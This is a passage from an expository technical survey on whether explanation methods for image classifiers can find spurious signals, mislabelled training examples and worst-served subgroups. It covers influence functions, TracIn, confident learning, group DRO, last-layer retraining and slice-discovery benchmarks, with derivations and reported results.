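Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the correction method that worked most consistently in their study, does not need these labels. It changes an image just enough to alter the model's output and shows both versions to a "teacher", who judges whether the change removed genuine evidence for the class. Bender helped invent this method, so others need to confirm the result. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives a reason to prefer altered images to heat maps, which can miss some kinds of spurious behaviour, such as sensitivity to geometric transformations. In principle, an altered image could show a background becoming blurred, which a heat map cannot. The paper also warns that models trained on vast and varied datasets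 still pick up spurious signals.

Bacha and George (2025) combine two of the older families of explanation methods in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. Their method links a prediction to specific regions of specific training images, and they report that it exposed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution missed. The method searches the training data because any signal the model learned must be present there, even if the test images lack it.

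An outside auditor may not have the training data. *UNBOX* (2026) presents a method that works without it, by generating images that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence and collecting words that describe them. For "baseball player", the method found general features of outdoor sports more than features specific to baseball, which is consistent with the classifier's tendency to confuse the class with soccer. Such examples are suggestive, but they can't be scored against a known answer because nobody planted the cues.

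Another approach is to ask a language model for possible spurious signals. *SpurLens* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, uses GPT-4 to list objects and background elements that often appear with a given class. An object detector must then find them in images, so the procedure drops candidates that would be hard to detect, such as "sunlight", one of the paper's examples. It would probably drop a blurred background too.

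## Can an explanation find training examples with wrong labels?

A mislabelled photograph is an ordinary picture with the wrong label, so a developer can't find the error by looking for a tag or blur in the image. Someone has to check training examples by hand, and a dataset may contain millions. An explanation method can help if it ranks the mislabelled examples near the top of the list to check.

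### How common wrong labels are

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller counted wrong labels in the test sets of ten popular collections of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they checked only a sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

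On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. The rate varied widely between datasets, from 0.15 percent for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 5.83 percent for ImageNet and 10.12 percent for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These measured rates are far below the 30 percent that Adebayo cites for Google Emotions, but the true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag.

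A label can also be wrong in several ways, and about half of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet have no single obvious correction. The workers agreed on a different label for 1,428 of them. In 597 images they saw both the given object and the one the algorithm suggested, in 293 they saw neither, and for the remaining 598 they reached no majority.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the test labels hardly changed the ranking of the models they compared. But the larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than the smaller ones. If the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet's test data rose by 6 percent, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A developer who saw only the uncorrected labels could then choose the worse model.

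### The label-flipping test

Checking for naturally occurring label errors takes a lot of human work, so most researchers plant errors instead. They change the labels of a known share of the training examples and train a model on the result. The method under test then ranks the training examples from most to least suspicious, and the researchers count how many of the changed labels appear near the top. Random changes may not resemble annotators' mistakes, but they let researchers know which examples they mislabeled.

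Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a developer has time to check 50. Checking 50 examples at random will find about 5 errors. If 60 percent of the top 50 examples in a ranking are mislabelled, checking those instead will find 30 errors and leave 70 in the data.

Researchers often summarise the ranking in one number. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured at each mislabelled example in the ranking. For a random ranking, average precision is close to the share of wrong labels in the data.

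AUC can make a poor ranking look good when errors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 examples are mislabelled, and a ranking places 500 correctly labelled examples first and all 100 errors directly after them, the AUC is about 95 percent. But a developer who checks the examples in that order finds no errors in the first 500. The average precision is about 9 percent, which better reflects this problem.

### Why heat maps do not help

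Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps can reveal wrong labels by flipping 10 percent of the training labels in their bird-versus-dog task. For a mislabelled training image, they compared the heat map from the network trained on the wrong label with one from a network trained on the right label. The structural similarity between the two was 0.73 to 0.99 across all the attribution methods, so a developer would have seen much the same map in either case.

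This is unsurprising, because the label $y$ does not appear in the formula for a gradient map, $|\nabla_x f_k(x)|$. A label can affect the map only through the network's parameters, and one label among $n$ contributes only $1/n$ of the average loss that training minimises. The network in this experiment also reached only 93.2 percent accuracy on its training set. If the researchers measured this against the flipped labels, as is usual, its predictions differed from 6.8 percent of the labels when 10 percent were wrong. It had probably not learned most of the errors, so those errors would have changed its maps little.

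Even a network that had memorised a wrong label could produce the same map. A two-class network can have a single output $p$, the probability of "bird", with $1-p$ as the probability of "dog". The gradients of $p$ and $1-p$ differ only in sign, and the gradient map discards the sign, so the map is the same whether it is computed for "bird" or "dog".

One could bring the label in by explaining the loss instead of the class score. If $s$ is the network's score before it becomes a probability, and $y$ is 1 for a bird and 0 for a dog, the usual loss for such a network gives

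$$\nabla_x \ell = (p - y)\,\nabla_x s .$$

The label changes only the factor $p-y$, which can make the whole map stronger or weaker or reverse its sign. This factor is the difference between the prediction and the label, so the developer can calculate it without a heat map. The developer can therefore look for wrong labels by listing the training examples on which the network and the label disagree.

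### Deriving the influence function

Training-point ranking is better suited to finding wrong labels because it scores each training example together with its label. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) derives the influence function as follows.

Write $R(\theta)$ for the average training loss, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise it. With a small extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z_i$, the minimum moves to $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, where

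$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla \ell(z_i,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0 .$$

Let $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ be the shift in the parameters. For a small shift, each gradient at the new point is roughly the gradient at the old point plus the second derivatives times $\Delta$. With $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$, this gives

$$0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla \ell(z_i,\hat\theta) + \big[H + \epsilon \nabla^2 \ell(z_i,\hat\theta)\big]\Delta .$$

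The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ was a minimum. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta \approx -\big[H + \epsilon \nabla^2 \ell(z_i,\hat\theta)\big]^{-1} \epsilon\, \nabla \ell(z_i,\hat\theta) \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

The second step drops the $\epsilon$ term inside the bracket, which is negligible if $\epsilon$ is small. By the chain rule, the loss on a test example $z_t$ then changes by about $\nabla \ell(z_t)^\top \Delta$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence function, $\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_t) = -\nabla \ell(z_t)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_i)$.

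Every example starts with a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so deleting one means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The predicted change in the test loss is therefore $-\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_t)/n$.

We can check the formula by hand on a mean. Take the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 9, and let the model be one parameter $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$. The average loss is smallest at the mean, so $\hat\theta = 3$. The second derivative is 1, and the gradient for the number 9 is $\hat\theta - z = -6$. Removing the 9 corresponds to $\epsilon = -\tfrac14$, so the formula predicts a shift of $-(-\tfrac14)(1)(-6) = -1.5$. The actual shift is $-2$, because the mean of 0, 1 and 2 is 1.

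The error comes from the dropped term, which matters here because a weight change of a quarter, with only four numbers, is not tiny. With the term included, the bracket equals $1-\tfrac14 = \tfrac34$ and the predicted shift becomes $-1.5/\tfrac34 = -2$, which is exact. With a thousand numbers, the short formula would be off by only a tenth of a percent. For a deep network, the number of examples is rarely the main source of error.

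### Self-influence

Someone searching for wrong labels may have no particular test example in mind. Koh and Liang therefore measure how much each training example affects the loss on itself. This is its self-influence, here with the sign chosen so that larger means more suspicious:

$$\mathrm{SI}(z_i) = \nabla \ell(z_i)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_i).$$

Dividing it by $n$ approximates how much the loss on $z_i$ would rise if we deleted $z_i$ and retrained the model. Deleting one correctly labelled husky from a large dataset barely changes the loss on that picture, because the model learns the same thing from the other huskies. A husky labelled "teapot" may be the only reason the model gives that label a high probability for that picture, so deleting it raises the loss sharply.

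For the four numbers, the predicted and actual values are:

| Number | Loss before deletion | Predicted rise after deletion | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 18.00 | 9.00 | 14.00 |

All the predictions are too low, but they rank the numbers correctly, and a search for errors needs only the ranking. The loss before deletion gives the same ranking, and computing it doesn't require second derivatives.

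Koh and Liang tried self-influence on a spam filter. They flipped the labels of 10 percent of 4,147 training emails and fitted a logistic regression to the words in the emails. They then simulated a person who checked the emails in order of self-influence and corrected each wrong label. Over 40 repetitions with different flips, this found the errors faster than checking at random or checking the emails with the highest training loss first. Beating training loss is encouraging. But the experiment only tested a model that satisfies the assumption behind the derivation, since the loss for logistic regression with suitable regularisation is strictly convex.

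### TracIn and larger networks

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid that assumption by following the training process itself. Suppose that training takes one step on example $z_i$ with step size $\eta$. The parameters move by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z_i)$, so the loss on $z_t$ falls by about $\eta\,\nabla\ell(z_i)\cdot\nabla\ell(z_t)$. TracIn adds up these reductions over all the steps that used $z_i$. Replaying every step would be too expensive, so the practical version uses a few saved copies of the parameters, or checkpoints, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$:

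$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z_i,z_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_k)\cdot\nabla\ell(z_t,\theta_k).$$

The formula contains no $H$ and does not require the model to have reached a minimum, but it relies on other approximations. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the ideal version unrealistic because it assumes training on one example at a time with plain gradient descent. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), says that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

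Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They changed 10 percent of the labels, each to the wrong class that a network trained on clean data scored highest. The first 20 percent of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the 5,000 errors. The same share of the rankings from influence functions and a third method, representer points, contained less than half.

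The gap may have been so large because the network had memorised most of the wrong labels. It reached 99.6 percent training accuracy on the contaminated data. If that was measured against the labels it was given, it had memorised at least 96 percent of the wrong ones. By the end of training, a memorised error looks much like any other example the network gets right. Influence functions use only the final parameters, whereas TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints, from before the network had learned many of the errors. Garima and colleagues found that different checkpoints exposed errors in different classes, with more deer and frogs early on and more trucks later.

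Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, provide further evidence for this explanation. Their main contribution is a faster way to approximate $H^{-1}$, using a technique called Arnoldi iteration to find the few directions in which the loss curves most. They compared it with LISSA, the slower approximation that Koh and Liang used, with TracIn, and with RandProj, which ignores $H$ and compares randomly compressed gradients. These are the average precisions, in percent, for a network with 800,000 parameters trained on MNIST with 20 percent of the labels changed:

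| Method | 10 passes through the data | 100 passes | 100 passes with regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISSA | 95.0 | 43.6 | 87.3 |
| Arnoldi | 92.9 | 42.3 | 80.2 |
| RandProj | 93.9 | 43.6 | 83.4 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint | 94.0 | 39.9 | 97.9 |
| TracIn, ten checkpoints | 98.7 | 72.1 | 99.0 |

Without regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that discourages memorising, longer training lowered the average precision of every method. Using the ten checkpoints recovered much of the lost precision. The choice of training schedule mattered far more than the choice of method, so a result from a single schedule is weak evidence of how well a method will find errors in somebody else's model.

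The second derivatives did not help on these digits, but they helped a great deal in machine translation. Schioppa and colleagues took batches of 4,096 German and English sentence pairs and shuffled the translations of 256 pairs in each. At their best settings, Arnoldi reached an average precision of 54.4 percent and RandProj 31.3 percent, where a random ranking would get about 6 percent. In a third test, with a large image network and 10 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10 changed, the two methods performed almost equally well. Schioppa and colleagues write that Arnoldi wins this test. It has the highest single score, 64.4 percent, but RandProj scored higher in four of the six settings they list.

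They also tested a dataset with naturally occurring errors, Paracrawl, which contains 100 million sentence pairs collected from the web, many of which are not translations. Training on the tenth of the data with the lowest self-influence raised translation quality from 17.8 to 30.8 BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. RandProj reached 28.6, and simple filtering rules reached 22.6. Training on only the 1 percent with the lowest self-influence gave 19.6, apparently because it left mostly short and simple pairs such as "Statistik Schweiz" and "Statistics Switzerland". An example can therefore have low self-influence because it is easy, as well as because it is correct.

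### Doubts about what the formula measures

In deep networks, the influence function often gives a poor estimate of what retraining would do. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, deleted training examples one at a time, continued training from the old parameters, and compared the predicted and actual changes in the loss on a test example. On MNIST, the correlation was 0.95 for a network with about 2,600 parameters but 0.24 for ResNet-50. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

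Regularisation again made a large difference. For a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 with it and 0.51 without. The estimates also got worse as networks grew deeper or wider, and they varied from one test example to another.

These results are weaker evidence against the search for wrong labels than they may seem. Basu and colleagues measured effects on a test example, not self-influence, and a method can get the size of an effect wrong and still rank the mislabelled examples first. On the small MNIST network, the estimates were also much better for the most influential training examples, which are the ones the search uses, than for those with low scores. But for ResNet-50 on MNIST, the rank correlation was only 0.22 even among the 40 examples with the highest estimates, so in a large network the order can be badly wrong too.

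Retraining is also an imperfect check on influence estimates. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network for two more passes on the full dataset, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679. A change that large can hide the effect of removing one image from 1.2 million. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) consider the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examine the metrics and procedures used to validate the estimates.

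*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the mismatch to five sources. Retraining usually starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes a small move from the existing ones. Programs add a "damping" term to make $H$ invertible, which keeps the parameters close to where they were. Training often stops before reaching a minimum, so retraining partly measures the effect of training for longer. The last two sources are the straight-line approximation and the numerical error in computing $H^{-1}$. The first three accounted for most of the mismatch, and the last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

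Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to a different question. They call the quantity it approximates the proximal Bregman response function. If $\theta^s$ are the parameters at which training stopped, deleting $z_i$ in this new sense means finding

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n D_j(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \frac1n\,\ell(z_i,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

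Here $D_j$ measures how far the model's output for example $j$ has moved from its original value, and $\lambda$ is the damping strength. The minus sign makes the model unlearn $z_i$ by getting worse on it, while the other two terms keep the model's outputs and parameters near their original values.

Later work has adopted this account. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it for language models, after listing four earlier papers that found the estimates inaccurate for modern networks. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the classical formula is undefined for networks with more parameters than the data can determine, and it compares the corrected estimate with plain gradient similarity to isolate what the second derivatives contribute. That comparison is for steering a model's internal activations, so it does not show which is better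 at finding wrong labels.

Bae and colleagues argue that the new quantity can still identify mislabelled examples. This seems right, since a model can unlearn a wrong label without disturbing much else. They also report that many researchers began measuring accuracy by whether a method finds corrupted labels because direct comparisons with retraining had gone badly. Success on the label test cannot make up for that failure, because a ranking can find wrong labels without predicting the effect of deleting them.

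### Baselines that explain nothing

The formula for logistic regression shows how much of self-influence is ordinary prediction error. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the label *other* than the one in the data. Koh and Liang's expression for the influence then reduces to

$$\mathrm{SI}(z_i) = q_i^2 \; x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i .$$

The training loss is $-\log(1-q_i)$, which also rises with $q_i$. Self-influence also includes the second factor, which is large for inputs unlike the rest of the data. For example, a mislabelled email full of rare words might have $q = 0.3$ and a second factor of 40, while a correctly labelled but borderline email might have $q = 0.5$ and a second factor of 10. Training loss ranks the borderline email higher (0.69 against 0.36), and self-influence ranks the mislabelled one higher (3.6 against 2.5). The rare words helped the model fit the wrong label,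 and the second factor corrects for this. That may be why self-influence beat training loss on the spam data.

TracIn's score in the CIFAR-10 test has a similar form. Garima and colleagues applied it only to the network's last layer. If $h$ is the list of numbers entering that layer, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ a list with 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere, the gradient for the layer's weights has squared length $\lVert p-y\rVert^2\lVert h\rVert^2$. An example's self-influence is the sum of this squared length over the checkpoints, weighted by step size. Without the factor $\lVert h\rVert^2$, it would be a weighted sum of the example's squared prediction errors during training.

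The natural baseline would therefore have been the training loss averaged over the same checkpoints. Garima and colleagues compared TracIn only with other influence methods, though they mention in a footnote that one can detect wrong labels without any notion of influence. Schioppa and colleagues also compared only influence methods in their tests with planted errors. Without the baseline, it is hard to know how much of TracIn's lead comes from tracing influence and how much from using checkpoints from before the model had memorised the errors.

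Confident learning, the algorithm Northcutt and colleagues used to count label errors, solves the memorisation problem differently, through cross-validation. It splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so no model predicts labels that it was trained on.

The algorithm then estimates how often each true class receives each label. It counts an image labelled "tiger" as a probable cheetah if its predicted probability for "cheetah" is at least as high as the average among images labelled "cheetah". From these counts it estimates the total share of wrong labels, $\rho$. Finally it ranks the examples by the margin between the given label $i$ and the best alternative,

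$$\hat p(i;x) - \max_{j\neq i}\hat p(j;x),$$

and flags the $\rho n$ examples with the lowest margins. An image labelled "tiger" with probabilities of 0.05 for "tiger" and 0.90 for "cheetah" has a margin of $-0.85$ and would be near the top. The estimate assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, so it ignores the fact that a blurred tiger is easier to mislabel than a sharp one.

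On average, the workers confirmed that 51 percent of the flagged labels were wrong. For ImageNet they confirmed 54 percent, where checking labels at random would have found errors in about 6 percent. The share ranged from 15 percent for MNIST, which has few errors, to 90 percent for AudioSet, a collection of sound clips. Because these errors occurred naturally, the result is more persuasive than a similar score on randomly flipped labels. Northcutt and colleagues chose confident learning partly because it had outperformed several other methods of finding label errors.

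Confident learning needs only labels and predicted probabilities, so it works with any classifier. It uses no gradients and does not explain the model's predictions. If an explanation method finds wrong labels no better than confident learning does, its extra computation is not justified for this task, even if its mathematics is sound.

### From wrong labels to the errors they cause

A model can also help find wrong labels while relying on the wrong features. If an annotator mislabels a tagged pre-puberty radiograph as "adult", the network that recognises such images by the hospital tag will predict a different label, and any of these rankings may flag the image. The developer can then correct the label without learning that the network relies on the tag. This reliance can also cause false alarms, because the network may misclassify a correctly labelled pre-puberty image that has no tag.

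False alarms also occur with good models. Confident learning flagged two correctly labelled images, a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane. Such unusual examples may be valuable for training, so a person needs to check flagged examples before anyone removes them.

Unlike training loss and confident learning, influence methods can connect a particular error to particular training examples. When Schioppa and colleagues looked for the training images that most hurt the model on a correctly labelled 5, the top ones were all 5s with wrong labels. They show this only for individual digits, and they leave open whether their results on planted errors hold for other uses of influence.

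Koh and Liang give a more practical example, although its labels were correct. They removed most of the children from a dataset of diabetic patients, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital. They then trained a logistic regression on data from 20,000 patients to predict who would return. The model misclassified many children in the test data. For one of these children, chosen at random, the influence function ranked the four training children first, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. A search for the most similar patients might have found the same four children, but Koh and Liang do not report trying this.

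The label-flipping test could measure this ability with a small change. For each of several test errors caused by the flipped labels, an experimenter would correct only the flipped labels that the method ranks as most harmful to that test example, and retrain. If this fixes the errors more often than correcting the same number of other flipped labels does, the method has found labels responsible for the errors.

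## Can an explanation show which subgroup a model serves worst?

Koh and Liang knew in advance that their hospital model would have trouble with children, but the developer of an untested model doesn't know which group to examine. The term "worst-subgroup performance" covers three tasks. Discovery means finding a set of similar cases on which the model often fails, without group labels. Diagnosis means explaining why the model fails on a group. Repair means changing the model so that its worst-group accuracy rises.

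Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, if a skin-cancer model fails on dark skin, a clinic might fix it by adding photographs without learning whether the original training data had too few patients with dark skin or too many wrong labels for them.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and group DRO

Work on repair mostly uses datasets with known groups, such as Waterbirds and CelebA, two of the most common. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. The model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95 percent of each kind appear on the matching background, so the background is a planted spurious signal. The 4,795 training images are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds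 on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. A model that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the model must tell blond hair from dark hair. Gender is the spurious attribute. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network (ResNet-50) in the ordinary way, it fitted the training images almost perfectly. On Waterbirds, its average test accuracy was 97.3 percent, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 percent. On CelebA, its average accuracy was 94.8 percent and its worst-group accuracy 41.1 percent.

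Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In practice the program keeps a weight for each group. It raises a group's weight when the loss on that group is high, and scales each training step by the weight of the group that the example comes from.

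Group DRO needed strong regularisation as well as a new objective. With default settings, it reached 76.9 percent accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds but only 41.1 percent on CelebA. A large network can fit every training image, and once the loss is near zero in every group, there is almost nothing left for training to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used strong regularisation to prevent this. Ordinary training then fit the small group poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3 percent, while group DRO reached 84.6 percent.

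They gained a further 5.9 points by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss to counter overfitting, which is worst in small groups. With $C = 2$, their best setting, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the waterbirds.

With every method tuned, the reported worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were 63.7 percent for ordinary training and 91.4 percent for group DRO. On CelebA they were 47.8 and 88.9 percent. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2.0 on CelebA. A simpler method, which samples every group equally often, reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0 percent on Waterbirds and 83.3 percent on CelebA. Most of the improvement on these two datasets therefore came from having group labels rather than from group DRO's objective.

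### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network with group labels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces deep feature reweighting (DFR), which needs far fewer labels. DFR trains a network in the ordinary way, then discards the last layer, the one that turns the network's internal features into class scores. It replaces that layer with a logistic regression fitted to the features of a small labelled set of images, with equal numbers from each group. It repeats the fit with ten balanced subsets and averages the results.

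The table shows their comparison, with accuracies in percent. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains one network, uses the training examples that network gets wrong as stand-ins for the small groups, and gives those examples more weight when training a second network.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
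| Ordinary training | None | 98.1 | 74.9 | 95.3 | 46.9 |
| JTT | Tuning | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| DFR | Retraining the last layer and tuning | 94.2 | 92.9 | 91.3 | 88.3 |

Kirichenko and colleagues also investigated why such a small change works. They took a network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images and tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent. Even for a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4 to 94 percent. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their last layers gave the background too much weight.

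This doesn't hold for every spurious signal. In one of their artificial datasets, the top half of each image was a handwritten digit that predicted the class perfectly, and the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck. The networks learned the easy digit, and retraining the last layer could not fully recover the information about the vehicle. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, also warn that networks can discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrain on features selected from all layers and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

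### Repair without explanation

Group DRO and DFR each take images, class labels and group labels and return a better model, but they do not explain why the original model failed. High worst-group accuracy after repair is therefore no evidence that anyone has explained the failure, so it does not by itself test an explanation method.

The group labels also already contain much of the diagnosis. Someone who divides Waterbirds by background already suspects that the background matters. If researchers use those labels in an explanation method and repair the model based on its output, they can't attribute the improvement to the explanation.

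A repair based on a method's diagnosis can succeed even if the diagnosis is wrong. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without giving the training program the labels for who was male. They instead supplied labels for a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and for four distractors (glasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). Together with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9 percent accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7 percent when it used the true attribute and 37.8 percent for ordinary training. A repair based on a method that wrongly blamed lipstick would therefore have produced most of the improvement.

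Real datasets seldom come with group labels, so an explanation could help by finding the groups, which would save developers the labelling, or by identifying the cause, which would tell them what to fix. But methods that explain nothing can also do without most of the labels. JTT needs them only for tuning, and it comes within 4.7 points of group DRO on Waterbirds and 7.8 on CelebA. An explanation method that supplies the groups would have to beat JTT, and these gaps leave little room to do so on these two datasets.

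### How slice discovery works

Slice discovery is the automatic search for coherent subsets, or slices, on which a model makes many errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that embeds the examples, clusters them and describes the clusters.

Domino computes the embedding with a separate model such as CLIP, which was trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers $z$ and text into a list of the same length, so that the lists for a picture and a fitting phrase are close together.

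Domino then sorts the examples into slices with a mixture model, a statistical model in which each slice $S_j$ has its own typical embeddings, true labels $y$ and predicted labels $\hat y$. It chooses the slices to make the data as probable as possible, maximising

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this groups images with similar CLIP embeddings. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the labels and predictions, so examples with the same kind of error tend to fall into the same slice.

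Domino describes a slice by averaging the embeddings of its examples, subtracting the average embedding for the slice's most common class, and finding the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. Suppose a classifier uses sky to detect birds. One slice will contain pictures of empty sky that the classifier labelled "bird". Subtracting the average embedding of pictures without birds removes what those pictures have in common, so the difference should resemble the embedding of the phrase "sky".

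Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their method, Domino, in 1,235 settings made from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each setting they planted a slice, or subgroup, with one of three faults: a rare subclass, a correlation between the label and something else, or a subclass with many wrong labels. Domino identified the planted slice in 36 percent of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the slice's correct name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35 percent of rare slices, 41 percent of correlation slices and 39 percent of noisy-label slices.

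A naive baseline that sorted examples by their true and predicted labels, as in a confusion matrix, did better on the correlation slices. If a classifier uses sky to detect birds, for example, its false positives will mostly be empty skies, so one cell of the confusion matrix already contains the slice.

The choice of embedding also raises doubts about whether slice discovery explains the model. With trained classifiers, slice discovery worked much better using embeddings from outside models than using the classifier's own internal features. The difference on photographs was nearly 15 points of precision, which is the share of a returned slice's top ten examples that belong to the planted slice. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on sky must represent sky somewhere. Domino is useful because it needs only the model's outputs, but for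 the same reason it doesn't show how the model computes them.

### Testing the discovery methods on known blind spots

A classifier trained on real photographs may fail on subgroups that the researchers didn't plant. If a method finds one of these, a test that recognizes only planted subgroups counts the correct discovery as an error. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with SpotCheck, which generates artificial images of simple shapes. A network is trained to detect whether an image contains a square. The researchers create a blind spot by mislabeling every training image that has a certain combination of features, such as a blue square beside a striped circle, so the network learns to fail on exactly that combination.

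They count a returned set as belonging to a blind spot if at least 80 percent of the set's images lie inside that blind spot. A blind spot counts as found if the sets that belong to it together cover at least 80 percent of its images. The discovery rate is the share of a network's blind spots that the method finds. The false discovery rate is the share of returned sets that belong to no blind spot.

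Plumb and colleagues compared three existing methods with their own PlaneSpot, which reduces the network's features to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence and clusters the result. They tested the methods in 100 artificial settings and then in 65 settings with real photographs from MS COCO, where they relaxed both thresholds to 50 percent. They could not compute a false discovery rate for the photographs because the networks may have had other blind spots.

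| Method | Artificial images: discovery rate | Artificial images: false discovery rate | Photographs: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Even with easier thresholds, the best method missed more than half of the planted blind spots in photographs. Discovery rates fell as the number of blind spots in a network rose from one to three, partly because the methods merged separate blind spots into one set. Most methods also did worse on more narrowly defined blind spots. A real model may well have many narrow blind spots, so tests with a single planted one probably overstate how well the methods work. However, the researchers concede that blind spots planted with wrong labels may differ from those that arise naturally.

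They also point out that a returned slice can badly misrepresent the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of pictures of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors may return only the other 10 percent, and the developer will conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people. To show which subgroup a model serves worst, a developer who finds a cluster of errors must therefore also describe the group, collect new examples that fit the description, and measure the model's accuracy on those.

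### From a failing group to its cause

Domino's benchmark includes failures with three different causes, but its naming test doesn't measure whether a method identifies the cause. If a model fails on pictures of one breed of dog, the breed's name counts as correct whether the training data had too few pictures of that breed or had the wrong labels for them. The developer should collect more pictures in the first case and correct the labels in the second.

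In *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) try to find slices whose errors are all "wrong for the same reason", which they define using influence functions. Each test example has a list of influences, one for every training example. Two test errors count as having the same cause if their lists are similar.

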